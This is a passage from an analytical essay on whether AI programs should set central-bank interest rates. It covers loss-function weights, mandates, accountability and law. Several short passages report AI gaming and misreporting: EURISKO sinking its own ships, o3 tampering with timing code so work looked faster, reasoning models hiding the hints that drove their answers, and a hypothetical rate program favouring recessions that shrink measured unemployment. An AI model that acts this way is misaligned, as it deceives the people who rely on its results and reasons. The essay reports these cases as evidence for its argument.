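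Other episodes, such as the 1970s and 2021, count against the officials. Lucas reported that forecasters who adjusted their models by judgement did better than the published models alone, but much of the adjustment required little insight. If a model's forecasts had been too high for several quarters, the forecaster lowered the next one by the average error, which a program can easily do too.

People have a clearer advantage when the break is visible. In March 2020, everyone on the committee knew the economy had changed weeks before the statistics showed it. A program whose only inputs were inflation and the output gap would not have detected the change in those weeks. A language model with access to the news would be at much less of a disadvantage.

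When the economy changes gradually, officials and programs depend largely on the same noisy figures. Suppose average inflation shifts by half a point and quarterly inflation normally varies around its average by one point. By the formula used earlier for a trial, but with the old average already known, it takes about 31 quarters, or nearly eight years, to detect the shift reliably. Someone who identifies it after one year may be perceptive or lucky, and a few episodes are not enough to tell which. Economists could use the AI boom to collect better evidence. Before each meeting, officials and a program could each record an estimate of how much recent growth came from productivity, and economists could compare the estimates with revised data years later.

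## Stating what the system should aim at

Suppose a program assessed the AI boom correctly and predicted exactly how far each rate rise would lower inflation and raise unemployment. Someone would still have to specify how much unemployment to accept in exchange for lower inflation before the program could choose an interest rate. Supporters of delegation assume that the law has settled this, and some officials talk as if it has. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said in Axios' *How the Fed would respond to AI-pocalypse* (2025), "Our mandates are very clear: price stability, full employment". In October 2026 Warsh told reporters that there was "no lack of clarity in our purpose", according to the Federal Reserve's transcript.

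Orphanides (2024), in *The Federal Reserve’s Evolving Interpretation and Implementation of Its Mandate*, calls the same mandate "muddled" and argues that the Fed cannot reach all its goals at once. Daly was explaining that economic growth isn't one of the goals, so her point was narrower than it sounds. The names of the goals are clear enough, but a program needs much more than their names.

### What the two mandates leave open

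The European Central Bank (ECB) seems to have clearer instructions than the Fed. Article 127 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes price stability the bank's "primary objective". The bank must also support the EU's general economic policies, but only "without prejudice" to price stability. The aims behind those policies include full employment, environmental protection and scientific progress.

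A program that applied this ranking literally would almost never get to the second objective, because inflation is almost never exactly on target. It would put even a small improvement in inflation ahead of any number of jobs. The ECB avoids this by aiming for 2 percent "over the medium term", a phrase the bank chose itself.

| Question | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|
| How much does employment count? | No weights in the law; the Fed promises a "balanced approach" | Less than price stability, by an unstated amount |
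| How soon must inflation return to target? | Not in the law | Not in the treaty; "medium term" in the bank's own target |
| Which price index? | The Fed chose one | The bank chose a different one |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Not in the law | Not in the treaty |
| Does financial stability count? | As a risk to the other goals, by the Fed's own reading | The bank must contribute to other authorities' work on it |
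| Who should bear the cost? | Not in the law | Not in the treaty |

The Federal Reserve's answers come from its *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2025), which the committee wrote and can change.

The choice of price index can change the prescribed interest rate by more than a percentage point. According to the Federal Reserve's transcript of the September 2026 press conference, Warsh put inflation without food and energy at about 3.2 percent on the Fed's preferred index, personal consumption expenditures (PCE), and 2.4 percent on the consumer price index (CPI). With no output gap, Taylor's formula gives a rate of 5.8 percent with the PCE figure and 4.6 percent with the CPI figure. The CPI usually runs a few tenths of a point above the PCE index, so a central bank that used it would probably also pick a slightly higher target. Measured by the CPI, inflation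 was close to where it should be. The Straits Times' *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review* (2026) reported that Warsh has set up five task forces, including one on the Fed's approach to inflation. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast said they were due to report at the end of the year.

The time horizon can change which decision scores better. Suppose that raising the interest rate leaves inflation two points off target in the first year and one point off in the second, with unemployment one point too high in both years. Holding the rate leaves inflation two points off target in both years and unemployment on target. If the score is the sum of the squared misses, weighted equally, and lower is better, then holding is better over one year (4 against 5), but raising is better over two (7 against 8).

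Even the common practice of squaring misses involves a decision about risk. Suppose one policy is certain to miss the inflation target by 1.2 points, and another has an even chance of missing by 2 points or not at all. If the loss is the square of the miss, the first policy is better, with a loss of 1.44 against an expected loss of 2. If the loss is the size of the miss, the second is better, with an expected loss of 1 against a loss of 1.2.

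The usual loss function doesn't account for who bears the burden, because it contains one unemployment rate for the whole economy. Unemployment of 5 percent everywhere scores the same as 3 percent in one half of the country and 7 percent in the other. This omission is especially awkward for the ECB, which sets one interest rate for 21 countries.

### A choice that the data cannot make

Consider a single meeting at which the goals conflict. The loss function is now

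loss = (inflation miss)² + λ(unemployment miss)²

where λ is again the weight on the second goal. Raising the rate would leave inflation one point too high and unemployment two points too high. Holding would leave inflation two points too high and unemployment one point too high.

| λ | Loss from raising | Loss from holding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 | 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 | Raise |
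| 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Tie |
| 2 | 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 | 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 | Hold |

More data could make the estimates of the four misses more accurate, but no amount of data could determine whether λ should be 0.5 or 2, because that depends on how bad unemployment is compared with inflation. Research on how much each harms people's health or savings can inform the choice, but someone still has to decide how to weigh those harms against each other.

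Designers can also easily choose λ without noticing. Hinterlang and Tänzer gave inflation and the output gap equal weights in their reward, which sounds neutral but amounts to a λ of about 4 in this example. By Okun's law, one point of unemployment goes with about two points of output gap, and squaring the gap turns the two into four. A program with that reward would hold the rate.

### Goals that change in use

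Congress has not changed the Fed's goals since the 1970s, but the Fed has changed its understanding of them several times. Orphanides points out that the law did not change in October 1979, when Paul Volcker began his campaign against inflation. In 2012 the Fed's policy committee adopted the "balanced approach".

In 2020 the Federal Reserve made two more changes. It said it would respond to "shortfalls" of employment from the maximum level, rather than to deviations in either direction, and would aim for inflation somewhat above 2 percent after a period below it. In a program's loss function, the first change replaces the unemployment term with one that is zero whenever unemployment is at or below the sustainable rate. If the sustainable rate is 4 percent and actual unemployment is 3 percent, the old term adds λ to the loss and the new one adds nothing.

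The committee dropped both changes in August 2025. Employ America (2025), an advocacy group that had wanted to keep the shortfalls wording, reported that Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, cited "communications challenges". The group credited the shortfalls wording with helping bring about the fast recovery from the 2020 recession. Orphanides thinks the 2020 changes contributed to the inflation that followed.

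Some of this was more a change of strategy than of goal. According to Brookings' *The Fed does listen*, the 2020 version reflected the Fed's struggle to get inflation up to 2 percent. A program with a fixed loss function might have adapted to that by itself, as Flak's did to the floor on interest rates. But no program could have inferred from its loss function that very low unemployment had stopped being a problem in its own right, so someone would have had to rewrite the function in 2020 and again in 2025.

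Rewriting a statement of aims properly takes time. For the 2025 revision of its statement, the Federal Reserve's policy committee held discussions at five consecutive meetings and drew on ten staff papers (Federal Reserve, 2025). It also heard from retirees, union members and small business owners at ten public events (Federal Reserve, *Q&As*, 2025).

Such a process is not possible in an emergency. During the Second World War the Fed held interest rates down so that the government could borrow cheaply. It explained in a 1947 handbook, quoted by Orphanides, that "Prevention of inflation had to become secondary to providing the sinews of war". In a financial crisis, too, officials tend to work out their aims as they go. Danielsson and Uthemann cite legal research by Katharina Pistor, who found that politicians and courts tend to accept suspending a law if it blocks the most effective rescue.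 A program that treated the law as a fixed constraint would then be solving a different problem from the one its owners were trying to solve.

### Rewards that leave something out

People who write down an objective tend to leave out what they take for granted. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a program called EURISKO in a naval wargame. It beat all its human opponents, partly by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. The rules did not forbid this, though as Danielsson remarks, nobody has to tell a human admiral not to sink the fleet's own ships.

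Lenat wrote that his program had discovered "unrealistic loopholes that hadn't been foreseen" rather than fundamental principles of fleet design. Danielsson and Uthemann recount that the organisers changed the rules after each of the program's three victories, and finally told Lenat that he and his program were no longer welcome. Wargame organisers can close a loophole before the next tournament, but a central bank might discover one only after a recession.

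Danielsson and Uthemann also asked ChatGPT whether admirals may sink their own ships. It gave a sensible answer, though its training data probably included accounts of EURISKO. A model can correctly describe what people want and still not do it. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3, when told to make a program run faster, had in one case tampered with the timing code so that the result looked fast. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended this, and it answered no each time.

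An interest-rate program could find similar loopholes. Suppose 6 of every 100 people in the workforce are unemployed, and the target is 4 percent. If two of the six give up looking for work, official statistics no longer count them in the workforce, and unemployment falls to 4 in 98, or 4.1 percent. The squared miss from the target drops from 4 to about 0.01, although nobody has found a job. A program with this loss function could come to favour long recessions that discourage people from looking for work.

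The usual loss function also has no term for the interest rate. A program could move the rate from 1 percent to 9 and back without hurting its score, unless the simulated economy contained banks that could fail. Flak's penalty for large changes fixes this problem, but somebody had to think of it and decide how large the penalty should be. Designers can find many such problems by inspecting what a trained policy does under unusual conditions, but they can't be sure of finding all of them, because they may not think to check for something they also left out of the loss function.

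### Ways to choose the weights

Legislators could set λ themselves. The Congressional Research Service reports that in May 2026 a House committee worked on H.R. 5396, a bill that would leave price stability as the Fed's only goal. The bill would set λ to zero, and the program in the example would then raise the rate.

Congress has also tried setting numerical goals. In 1976 Senator Hubert Humphrey wanted explicit employment goals, with government jobs to make up any shortfall, according to the Richmond Fed (2011). The 1977 law left them out, but a 1978 act that bears Humphrey's name set national goals for 1983 of 4 percent unemployment and 3 percent inflation. Inflation in 1983 was about 3 percent, but unemployment averaged 9.6 percent. The act included no usable weights for trading one goal off against the other when the country could not meet both.

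The evidence on how much the legal weights matter is mixed. The Congressional Research Service compares the United States with the eurozone, where price stability comes first. Inflation averaged 2.1 percent in the United States and 1.7 percent in the eurozone from 2000 to 2020, and 4.5 and 4.2 percent from 2021 to 2025. One explanation for the similarity is that a central bank with a single goal still watches employment because it helps predict inflation. Another is that officials interpret their mandates flexibly. A program would give a legislated λ exactly the effect it has in the formula, so the similar results of the Fed and the ECB offer little reassurance that the choice of λ would matter little.

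A second approach is to infer λ from past decisions. Where officials make thousands of similar decisions, as in routine bank supervision, Danielsson and Uthemann expect a system to learn the objectives partly by watching the officials. Inferring λ from interest rate decisions is harder, because they reflect what the committee believed as well as what it wanted. Suppose a committee with a λ of 0.5 faces the choice in the table but wrongly expects inflation to be a point and a half lower than the table shows under either option. It expects to miss the inflation target by half a point either way, so it holds the rate to protect jobs. An observer who knows only the true misses would conclude that λ was above 1.

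Economists disagree about 2021 for this reason. Orphanides attributes the Fed's delay in raising rates to an excessive emphasis on employment. The Congressional Research Service blames the mistaken forecast that inflation would fade, and notes that unemployment had already fallen below 5 percent by September 2021. Training a program on that year would build one of these views into it, and its designers might never notice.

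Inference also copies whatever officials wanted in the past, including preferences that the public would now reject. Fitting one λ to the 1970s and 1980s together would average two policies, even though the Fed adopted the second as a deliberate break from the first.

The third approach is for the program to lay out the options and leave the choice to people. In the example, it would report both pairs of misses and add that raising is better if λ is below 1. The committee would only have to agree on whether λ was above or below 1. This keeps the most contentious judgement with officials, though whoever decides which options and consequences the program reports still has a lot of influence. It also gives up much of what supporters hoped to gain, because officials who choose afresh at every meeting have the commitment problem that Kydland and Prescott described.

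### Whether to write the weights down

Supporters of delegation can use this difficulty as an argument for it. Officials already choose a λ whenever they vote on a conflict between the goals, but they don't have to state it, and nobody elected them. If they had to write it down for a program, voters and legislators could argue about the number. Orphanides, who does not propose a program, thinks a clearer goal from Congress would improve accountability. The Mercatus Center complains that the current discretionary language lets the Fed's chairman blame any instability on outside events.

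However, vague wording helps people who disagree work together. The Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee announces approval of updates to its Statement* (2025) records that the committee approved its 2025 statement unanimously, and the phrase "balanced approach" commits nobody to a number. A member with a λ of 0.5 and another with a λ of 2 can both sign it. They can also vote together at most meetings, since lower rates serve both goals in an ordinary recession. Settling λ first would require them to resolve a dispute that might not affect a decision for years.

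They could vote on λ as they vote on the interest rate. If λ were the only thing in dispute, the middle one of their preferred values would beat any other in a majority vote. But they would also have to settle the horizon, the index and the attitude to risk, and with several questions open, there may be no package that a majority prefers to every alternative.

A committee could instead publish a range for λ, say from 0.5 to 2, and have the program calculate the best rate at each end. At most meetings the two rates would probably be close. When they were far apart, the public would learn that the members disagreed about values as well as forecasts, which it cannot learn from a 9–3 vote.

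## Who answers for the decision

If a central bank published the weight it gives to unemployment, voters would know what its program was meant to achieve, but they would still want someone to question when it failed. The central bankers whom Vasant Dhar met over lunch also wanted someone to blame, or, more formally, accountability.

### What accountability requires

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complains that people use "accountability" for almost anything good about government. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

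Under Bovens's definition, publishing information is not enough for accountability, because there may be no particular person or body that examines it. The decision-maker must also face possible consequences, whether or not the forum (the person or body hearing the account) ever imposes any. These can be informal, such as having to give an account in front of television cameras.

The Fed explains its decisions well. The law requires its board to record every vote on monetary policy, along with the reasons, and to report them to Congress each year, according to the text on the Federal Reserve's website. The Fed also publishes minutes and holds press conferences. Congress can question the chairman, who testifies twice a year.

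Federal Reserve officials face only weak consequences for their decisions. The president can decline to reappoint a chairman after four years. But a governor who has served a full fourteen-year term cannot serve another, so the president cannot penalize that governor by withholding reappointment, and can remove a governor early only "for cause".

In August 2025 President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over alleged mortgage fraud. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court left her in office while the case continues, because Trump had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. The five-justice majority didn't fully define "cause" but set a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. With a lower threshold, they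 reasoned, any misstep could become a pretext for removal, and a governor would know that when deciding how to vote. Four months later Cook was one of the two members who voted to raise rates again, against the president's known wishes.

The law therefore deliberately protects Fed governors from one of the consequences that would make them more accountable. A fair test of a learning system compares it with these officials, who explain their decisions at length but face little personal risk for them.

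### Tucker's conditions for unelected power

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in his 2018 book *Unelected Power* when a democracy should give decisions to officials voters cannot remove. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his seven conditions for doing so, which he wrote for agencies run by people. The table applies them to interest rates.

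| Tucker's condition | Rate-setting committee | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal | Partly | Only after someone fixes the weights |
| Preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Yes, for inflation | Yes, for inflation |
| Commitment is a problem | Yes | Yes, for whoever can change the program |
| The tools work and outside experts can assess them | Mostly | Only if outsiders can run the program |
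| No big choices about distribution or values | Disputed | Disputed, and built in beforehand |
| The legislature can oversee the agency | Yes | Yes, by questioning those who run it |
| Public esteem can bind the policymakers to the goal | Yes | No |

In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker argues that expertise is not a sufficient reason to delegate, because experts could publish advice and let politicians decide. The same objection applies to the favourite argument of supporters of an algorithmic Fed, that a machine would know more. Tucker thinks the best reason to insulate a decision from politics is commitment, which an official can provide if failure would damage a reputation they value.

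Reputation matters here because it stops officials from breaking a promise. A program has no reputation to lose, but while it is frozen, only the people able to replace its file can break the promise. Tucker's last condition should therefore apply to them, which would rule out leaving that job to engineers whose names the public doesn't know.

Two of Tucker's rules for designing an agency are harder to satisfy. If the law prescribes a rule for using the instrument, legislators must understand that rule and the public must be able to follow it in broad terms. A neural network would fail this test even if anyone could download it. Tucker also wants a voting committee of equals with long, staggered terms, so that no single politician can fill it with allies. A government that installed a program would in effect appoint all twelve voters at once, with no end to their terms.

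None of this rules out delegation on its own. Money and Banking judged that the Fed falls short of Tucker's conditions because its goals are not ranked, yet still found the case for its independence compelling.

### The accountability argument

The argument against delegation goes further than Tucker's conditions:

1. Someone must be accountable for a decision that affects nearly everyone in the country.
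2. An accountable actor must be able to suffer consequences, and a program cannot.
3. An accountable actor must be able to give its real reasons, and a program cannot.
4. When a program takes the decision, no person is responsible for it either.

Therefore a government should not let a program set the interest rate.

According to Danielsson, officials can explain in advance how they would handle a hypothetical crisis. After a real one, senators can make them testify, and those who did badly can lose their jobs, their reputations or even their freedom. He writes that people could try to hold an AI to account too, "but it will not care".

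### Penalties

Danielsson is right that nobody can punish a program. How much this matters depends on what penalties are for. One purpose is to give officials a reason to be careful. Developers don't need penalties to improve a program's behaviour, because they can change it directly. Another is to show the public that failure has consequences, and retraining a network would not satisfy many people who had lost their homes.

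But central bankers seldom face such consequences either. The Senate confirmed Jerome Powell for a second term as Federal Reserve chairman by 80 votes to 19 in May 2022, when US inflation was above 8 percent. A 1989 New Zealand law allowed the government to dismiss the central bank's governor for missing the inflation target, but when inflation exceeded the target in the mid-1990s, the governor, Don Brash, kept his job. Australia is a partial exception. Its central bank governor, Philip Lowe, suggested that rates would probably stay near zero until 2024 but began raising them in May 2022, and the government replaced him when his term ended the following year.

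These cases suggest that the country would give up less by delegating than Danielsson's list of punishments implies. Consequences may still matter, since officials can care about how history will judge them even without a formal penalty. No Fed chairman wants to be remembered like Arthur Burns, who presided over much of the inflation of the 1970s.

### Reasons

A language model can produce a page of reasons for any interest rate. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that led to its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time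 and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent.

In Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation of the Fed, a president's public demand was enough to shift the agents' decision. Central banks should worry about this result in particular, because a model could move towards the interest rate the president demanded and then justify its decision only by reference to the labour market.

Other evidence from 2025 is more encouraging. When METR made the hints so complicated that a model could use them only by working through them in writing, the written reasoning nearly always revealed that the model had used the hint. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and measured how often a model gave the same answer to both and defended it with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini, the model behind the MiniFed simulation, did this on 13 percent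 of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only 0.04 percent when it could reason at length first. These models are now old, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but a central bank could run the same checks on any model before each meeting.

Committees don't always give their real reasons either. Twelve people may vote for a rise for twelve different reasons and then negotiate the wording of one joint statement. In a 1977 experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. About 40 percent chose the pair on the far right, many more than chose the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

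A network trained by reinforcement learning does not output reasons for its decisions, but anyone with a frozen copy can rerun a decision on different data. Suppose that inflation was 3 percent with no output gap at one meeting, and 4 percent with a gap of +1 at the next, and that the network raised the interest rate from 4 to 6 percent. A senator asks how much of the increase was due to inflation. To find out, the staff run the network with 4 percent inflation and no gap, then with 3 percent inflation and a gap of +1, neither of which occurred.

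| Inflation | Output gap | Program's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 3 | +1 | 4.25 |
| 4 | +1 | 6.00 |

The staff can now say exactly what the program would have done if output had not risen: it would have set 5 percent. No governor could answer that with the same certainty. But the staff can't give the senator a single figure for how much of the rise was due to inflation. If they change inflation first, it accounts for 1 point. If they change it last, it accounts for 6 − 4.25 = 1.75 points, because this program reacts more strongly to inflation when output is higher. The Shapley value, a common convention, averages over the possible orders and assigns 1.375 points to inflation and 0.625 to output. That is a reasonable way to divide the credit, though the program did not use any such division to choose the rate.

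Rerunning a decision also requires keeping the model and the exact inputs. The Fed publishes its transcripts after five years, and companies that rent out language models often retire them sooner, so a central bank would need its own copy of the model.

Bovens asks for both an explanation and a justification, and even a perfect replay provides only the explanation. It shows how the rate depended on the data, but not why it should depend on the data in that way. The justification lies in the loss function and the simulated economy, and the people who chose them can testify about both.

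### Whether anyone is left responsible

The best-known version of the last premise is the "responsibility gap", which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. We normally blame people for what they could foresee and control. The makers of a system that learns can't foresee everything it will do, and its operators can't control it closely, so Matthias concluded that in some cases it would be unfair to blame anyone.

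An American court recently rejected a practical version of this excuse. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, had pasted descriptions of humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). According to Ascher's *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026), they accepted all the answers and cancelled more than 1,400 grants, including one to a whaling museum that wanted to offer an inclusive experience. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) puts the cuts at roughly $100 million.

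In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), the government's lawyers argued that the chatbot had only supplied context. Judge Colleen McMahon took this to mean "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT". She found that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, so the classifications were "the Government's own". She ruled the grant cancellations unconstitutional.

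The same reasoning would make a central bank legally responsible for the interest rates its program sets. It is less clear that it closes Matthias's gap. DOGE's criterion was written in the prompt, and anyone who read the answer about the whaling museum could see that something had gone wrong. A committee that installed a learned policy could not point to a written criterion, and a bad interest rate can look sensible for a year.

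Responsibility for adopting a system is easier to establish. Officials can foresee that a network might behave badly at levels of inflation that were absent from its training data, even if they can't foresee how. They can be asked whether they tested for this, who warned them and what they did about it. Engineers and drug regulators already answer for tests in this way.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a program outlasts the official who installed it. A chairman might install a program in 2028 and retire in 2030, and the program might fail in 2037. The new chairman could blame the old one, who could reply that the program worked well on the economy of 2028. A law could prevent this by requiring a named official to certify at every meeting that the program was still fit to use, and to answer for that certification. But the law could also create what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare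 Elish calls a "moral crumple zone," in which the nearest human takes the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to stop. For the law to be fair, the certifying official would need the staff to check the program and the authority to suspend it.

### Accountability for the analysis

Central banks already have a milder form of this problem, because learning systems now contribute to the analysis that committees read. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, notes that the European Central Bank uses machine learning to forecast inflation and assess its risks in real time. People still make every decision, but the forecasts influence which risks they discuss. Mustacchi argues that it can become harder to tell who was responsible in substance even when formal responsibility stays clear.

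She proposes extending accountability to the analysis behind a decision. Whenever a system plays a material part, the bank should be able to reconstruct what it produced, who reviewed the output, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it. She doesn't think the bank has to publish every output.

Central banks have arguably never been held to this standard. Their staff forecasts have always mixed models with judgement, and nobody could reconstruct exactly why an economist cut two tenths from a forecast in 2004. Mustacchi's list would still take little effort to keep, and a record of overrides would later show whether the humans or the system had been right when they disagreed.

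The larger gap in her proposal is the lack of a forum. A record kept inside the bank provides accountability in Bovens's sense only if somebody outside can demand it and ask questions. In Europe that could be the European Parliament, which already questions the European Central Bank's president. In the United States, the obvious candidate would be the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, but the law bars it from auditing the Fed's monetary policy decisions. Congress would have to change that law or have its committees hire people who could understand the record.

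### What the law allows

The Fed could not legally hand over its monetary policy vote to a learning system today. The Federal Reserve Act gives the Federal Open Market Committee's twelve votes to the Fed's board members and to five presidents or first vice presidents of the regional banks (Federal Reserve, *Section 12A. Federal Open Market Committee*). A substitute for a regional president must hold one of the same two posts. Board members must also take an oath and own no bank shares, so Congress clearly had people in mind.

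The Federal Reserve Board can delegate many of its functions, but only to its members, its employees, administrative law judges or the regional banks. *Frequently Asked Questions on the Board's Rules Regarding Delegation of Authority* (2025) quotes the statute's exception for functions "pertaining principally to monetary and credit policies". This exception matters because the board, not the full Federal Open Market Committee, sets the interest paid on banks' reserves, which is how the Fed carries out the committee's decision.

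Congress could change this, and *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) argues that the Constitution would not stop it. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may give an agency power to make rules only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Courts have accepted principles as loose as acting in the public interest. A learning system needs a mathematical objective, which is far more precise, so Coglianese and Lehr think delegating to one would easily pass the test.

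They also consider whether software is like a private company, since courts dislike giving public power to private parties. They think it isn't, because a program has no interests of its own, and officials specify it and can reject its output or switch it off. They compare it to a measuring device. Nobody thinks food regulators delegate a decision to a thermometer when they use one to decide how cold to keep fish.

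The thermometer is a poor comparison for a program that sets interest rates, because two good programs with different weights on unemployment should produce different rates, while two good thermometers should give the same temperature for a fish. Whoever sets the weights is therefore making policy. The argument from control is stronger, though it depends on officials being able to override the program in practice. Coglianese and Lehr's easy answer to the intelligible-principle test isn't available for large language models, which came into wide use after the article and don't have an objective function that specifies the policy goal.

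The law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argued in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that an agency weakens the case for its own discretion when it passes decisions to software it doesn't understand. Congress gives agencies discretion because their officials have expertise and can adapt to circumstances. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, argued that responsible use of machine learning might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than the present system does. Both arguments could be right about different agencies.

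Who owns the system also matters. The government may not give a private actor unsupervised public authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). If a central bank rented a model whose maker could update it without the bank's permission, a challenger could argue that the maker was helping to set interest rates.

The choice of institution to run the program also matters. On the day it protected Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook from removal, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes *Cook* as the only exception so far to the general rule that the president can dismiss senior executive officials. The exception rests on the long history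 of independent central banking. If Congress created a new agency to run the program, its head might well lack that protection, and a president who wanted lower rates could appoint someone willing to retrain the program.

Under current law, committee members could already read out a program's answer and vote for it. Coglianese and Lehr see no general legal problem with officials relying on aides or software as long as the officials can overrule them. The Act would then require the board to record the reasons for the vote, and "the program recommended it" would be a weak explanation. Probably no one could sue over the decision. In 1929 a federal appeals court refused to review the New York Fed's rate decisions, reasoning that judicial review would be an unthinkable burden on the banking system.

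European law is stricter about automated decisions, but mostly when they concern individuals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A parallel regulation binds the EU's own institutions, including the European Central Bank. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision when lenders rely on it heavily. A borrower could therefore challenge an automated refusal of a mortgage. Article 22 does not readily apply to a rise in the policy rate that makes mortgages more expensive, because it is not a decision about any individual and uses no personal data. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring and welfare eligibility among its high-risk uses, but not monetary policy.

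### When governments automated decisions

Governments have already let software make decisions that officials used to make, sometimes with terrible results. Critics of AI in government often cite three cases together, but only one involved a system that learned from data.

| System | How it worked | Official finding |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Fixed rule | Unlawful debts of about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people |
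| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–2015 | Fixed rules | 93 percent of 22,427 fully automated fraud findings wrong |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands, risk model from 2013 | Learned risk score, then officials | Unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data |

Robodebt was a scheme to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread each person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging assigned them A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when they had earned nothing, and so created a debt. People then had to find old payslips to prove they did not owe the money. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

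Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to compare claims with employers' records and treat mismatches as fraud. People who did not answer a questionnaire in time could face penalties of four times the amount they had received. When the agency reviewed about 31,000 cases in which staff had played some part, it found that 44 percent of the fraud findings were wrong.

The Dutch tax authority used a learning system to give each application for childcare benefit a risk score, with Dutch or foreign nationality as one of the inputs. The system sent the riskiest applications to officials, who were not told why they had scored high. The worst harm came after that, because the authority read the law as requiring parents to repay everything if they had made even a small mistake, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. People chose that reading, and they also applied it to families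 the model had never flagged. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

Robodebt and MiDAS each applied a crude rule exactly as written, so they are not evidence that learning systems make bad decisions. The three cases are better evidence of how governments behave once software is in place. Australian tribunal members began rejecting Robodebt's averaging in individual appeals in 2017. The department did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, where it might have lost publicly, and continued the scheme for more than two years.

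That also applies to interest rates, where mistakes would be harder to prove. People discovered the failure of Robodebt because individuals could use their payslips to show that the computer was wrong. Nobody has comparable proof that the policy rate should have been half a point lower, and there is no tribunal to hear the complaint. A central bank could therefore ignore warnings about its program more easily than the Australian department did, so independent access to the program would matter more.

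The cases also suggest that people can still be held responsible when decisions are automated. Investigators in Australia worked out who had known what, and in 2024 the public service commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times. In the Netherlands, the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to people it had wrongly accused. But the victims did not get answers quickly, since the Australian findings came nine years after the scheme began. The consequences were also uneven. Mark Rutte, who resigned as Dutch prime minister, won the election two months later and stayed in office until 2024.

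Albania went furthest in giving software a title. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised that it would make tenders free of corruption. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so it was a minister in name only. That December a court put the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegation concerned people at the agency, whom a court could summon and detain, not the software.

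## Advice, defaults and limited autonomy

Albania's Diella had a minister's title but no legal power to decide. The reverse could happen at a central bank, where officials might keep all their legal powers while a program in practice chose the interest rate. Several arrangements lie between today's committee and full automation, and a central bank could adopt some of them without a change in the law.

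### Six degrees of delegation

| Degree | Example | What the committee still does |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying data | A program turns social media posts into a daily index of expected inflation | Forecasts and decides |
| Forecasting | A program predicts inflation a year ahead if the rate stays at 4 percent | Decides |
| Recommending | A program advises a quarter-point rise | Accepts or ignores the advice |
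| Setting a default | The rate rises by a quarter point unless a majority agrees on another rate | Overrides, with reasons |
| Acting alone within limits | A program moves the rate by up to a quarter point per meeting | Sets the limits and makes any larger move |
| Acting alone | A program sets any rate it calculates | Nothing, until the law changes |

Making the program's recommendation the default can let it take effect without majority support. Suppose five of the twelve voters want the program's rate, four want a higher one and three want a lower one. If the program only advises, the voters have to bargain until a majority can support a rate. If the program's rate is the default, it takes effect with five supporters because the other seven can't agree on an alternative.

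### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss who approves whatever a well-informed subordinate proposes has formal authority but not real authority.

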